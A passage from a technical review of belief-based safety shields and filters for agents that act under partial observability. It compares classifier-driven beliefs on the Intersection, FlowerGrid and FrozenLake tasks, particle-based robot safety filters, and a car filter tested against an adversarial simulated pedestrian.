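The number of runs is also unclear. According to the table, each entry uses 200 runs, but the 95% interval printed for the single belief's 47% is 37–57%, which fits 100 runs. With 200 runs, it would be about 40–54%. The conformal shield's intervals do fit 200 runs. The results for the belief-based shields are therefore probably less precise than stated, although the large differences in stuck runs would remain.

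This test also assumed that the conformal shield's prediction sets were as reliable during the runs as they had been in the data, so it does not measure how much a changed mix of images would harm the shield.

### Using the classifier's own uncertainty

A table of error rates treats every report of "left" alike, whether the picture was sharp or blurred. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, keep more of the information in each image. Their image classifier gives a probability f(s|z) for each state s after seeing image z, and the agent uses these probabilities in place of the error rates:

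b′(s) is proportional to f(s|z) · y(s)

Here y(s) is the predicted probability, as in the ordinary Bayes update. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the classifier has a uniform prior over states. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the formula gives the standard belief.

Real classifiers are often wrong, so Schäfers and colleagues tried two adjustments based on a score u for how uncertain the classifier is. One ignores the image if u exceeds a limit, usually 0.1. The other mixes the classifier's answer with a uniform distribution over all states, which gets weight u, and ignores the image if u is 0.5 or more. Both adjustments still produce a single belief and don't guarantee that it is close to the correct one.

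The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In Intersection, a car must judge a traffic light from photographs and listen for an ambulance. In FlowerGrid, an agent navigates a 5 × 5 grid where each cell shows photographs of a different kind of flower. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice using pictures taken from above. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 runs; higher is better.

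| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | FrozenLake, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Use only the latest image | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Single belief | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Single belief, ignoring uncertain images | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Single belief, weighted by uncertainty | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
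| Perfect reading of the images | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

With clean images, the single belief did almost as well as perfect reading on every task. Keeping a history mattered most in FlowerGrid, where the classifier made more mistakes and the agent could use its earlier position to correct them. The adjustments didn't help, and ignoring uncertain images lowered the reward in two of the four columns.

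Schäfers and colleagues then corrupted a growing share of the images with random black and white dots. Some images stayed partly readable, with a classifier accuracy of about 40%, while others became pure noise. On FlowerGrid and FrozenLake, the belief-based methods still performed well and did better than ignoring the camera until almost every image was corrupted. On Intersection, performance fell further because the classifier often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and an uncertainty score can't catch such errors.

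The adjustments had mixed effects when images were corrupted. Ignoring uncertain images helped on Intersection when many images were noisy, but on FlowerGrid the agent did best with no adjustment. A classifier that can't distinguish between three flowers still rules out the others, and the agent loses this information if it ignores the image. The planner used images corrupted at the same rate as those in the test, so these experiments don't show what happens when the designers don't anticipate the noise.

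Mixing in equal probabilities also does little to protect against repeated errors. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in A or B, the classifier gives A a probability of 0.95, and u is 0.3. The weighted adjustment lowers 0.95 to 0.815. But after three such outputs in a row, the belief in A is 0.988, even if the same smear on the lens caused all three.

The results are average rewards, so they can't be compared directly with a shield's failure rates. An agent can earn a high average reward despite rare disasters, and Schäfers and colleagues don't report how often the car crossed on red or failed to give way to an ambulance.

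### Belief-based safety filters for robots

Two robotics papers from 2026 tested safety filters that, like a shield, check proposed actions against the agent's belief. Neither uses a belief envelope.

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) represent a single belief by thousands of particles, each a possible state of the robot. Their filter sets aside a small share of the particles, such as 1%, that have come closest to danger since the last measurement. It then changes the proposed control signal as little as possible while keeping all the other particles safe. A separate controller, trained in simulation, steers the robot towards places where it can find out its position.

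They ran 100 simulations of each of two navigation tasks, with and without the filter:

| Controller | Task 1: reached goal / stayed safe | Task 2: reached goal / stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal, with filter | 51% / 100% | 5% / 98% |
| Gathers information first, no filter | 100% / 3% | 97% / 41% |
| Gathers information first, with filter | 99% / 100% | 95% / 98% |

In both tasks, the best place to gather information was away from the goal. In the first task, it was right at the edge of the danger zone, and the filter turned almost certain failure into almost certain safety. The table also suggests that robots get stuck less often if they gather information first. With the filter on, a robot that headed straight for the goal often stopped short because its belief was too spread out, whereas one that first worked out where it was could usually finish. Scarbro and Mangal's controllers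 had no component for gathering information, and their shields didn't guide the agent towards useful observations.

The filter's guarantee weakens over time in the same way as theirs. If the filter allows a risk of δ between consecutive measurements, the probability of staying safe through M measurements is at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. In a third task, a robot can find its position only by bumping into walls, and Vahs and colleagues had to raise δ to 0.1 because the robot would not move otherwise. A 10-second run has 50 measurements, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for the whole run is about 0.5%. In the simulations, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

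They also tried the method on hardware. A robot floated on air bearings over a smooth floor to imitate weightlessness, and had to reach a repair station without entering forbidden areas. It could find its position only by detecting when it hit a wall, and it estimated its velocity from motion-capture data with added noise. The filter handled 8,000 particles and ran 50 times per second, about four times as often as the envelope shield could run on TaxiNet. The paper illustrates three successful runs but gives no failure rate, so the trials show that the method works in real time on a physical robot but don't measure how safe it is. The method also assumes the robot's sensor model is correct, so it doesn't address uncertain error rates.

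*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tested a filter for a car approaching a person crossing the road. The car can see the person's position but doesn't know whether they are walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine destinations they are heading for. The filter drops any hypothesis whose probability is below a set limit and protects the car against the worst action the person could take under the remaining hypotheses.

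In 1,000 simulated encounters with a person whose behaviour had been trained to cause accidents, a car with a filter that used its beliefs stayed safe in 94.3% and finished in time in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored those beliefs and prepared for any possible movement, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and finished in time in 37.6%. The more cautious filter may have been less safe partly because both filters relied on neural networks that only approximate the best response.

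Dropping unlikely hypotheses is risky if the belief is wrong, and the simulated person learned to exploit this by moving in ways that kept the car unsure. In 475 of a further 20,000 runs, the person did something that the remaining hypotheses excluded, and 338 of those runs ended in a safety failure. The hypotheses covered everything the person did in the other 19,525 runs, and only 100 of those failed.

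Hu therefore trained a second network to predict when the car's inference would be unreliable, and let the filter operate only when the inference was likely to be reliable. This excluded about 5% of starting situations and raised the certified safety rate from 97.34% to 99.21%. In the excluded situations, the car would have to hand over to a human driver or use a more cautious filter. The certified rate applies to the simulated person and the starting situations in the test, and Hu reports no trials with a real car.

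The air-bearing platform is the only physical robot in these experiments. Scarbro and Mangal tested belief envelopes only in simulation, though one of their four problems drew on real camera data. Neither they nor the two robotics papers describe a deployed system that uses an envelope.
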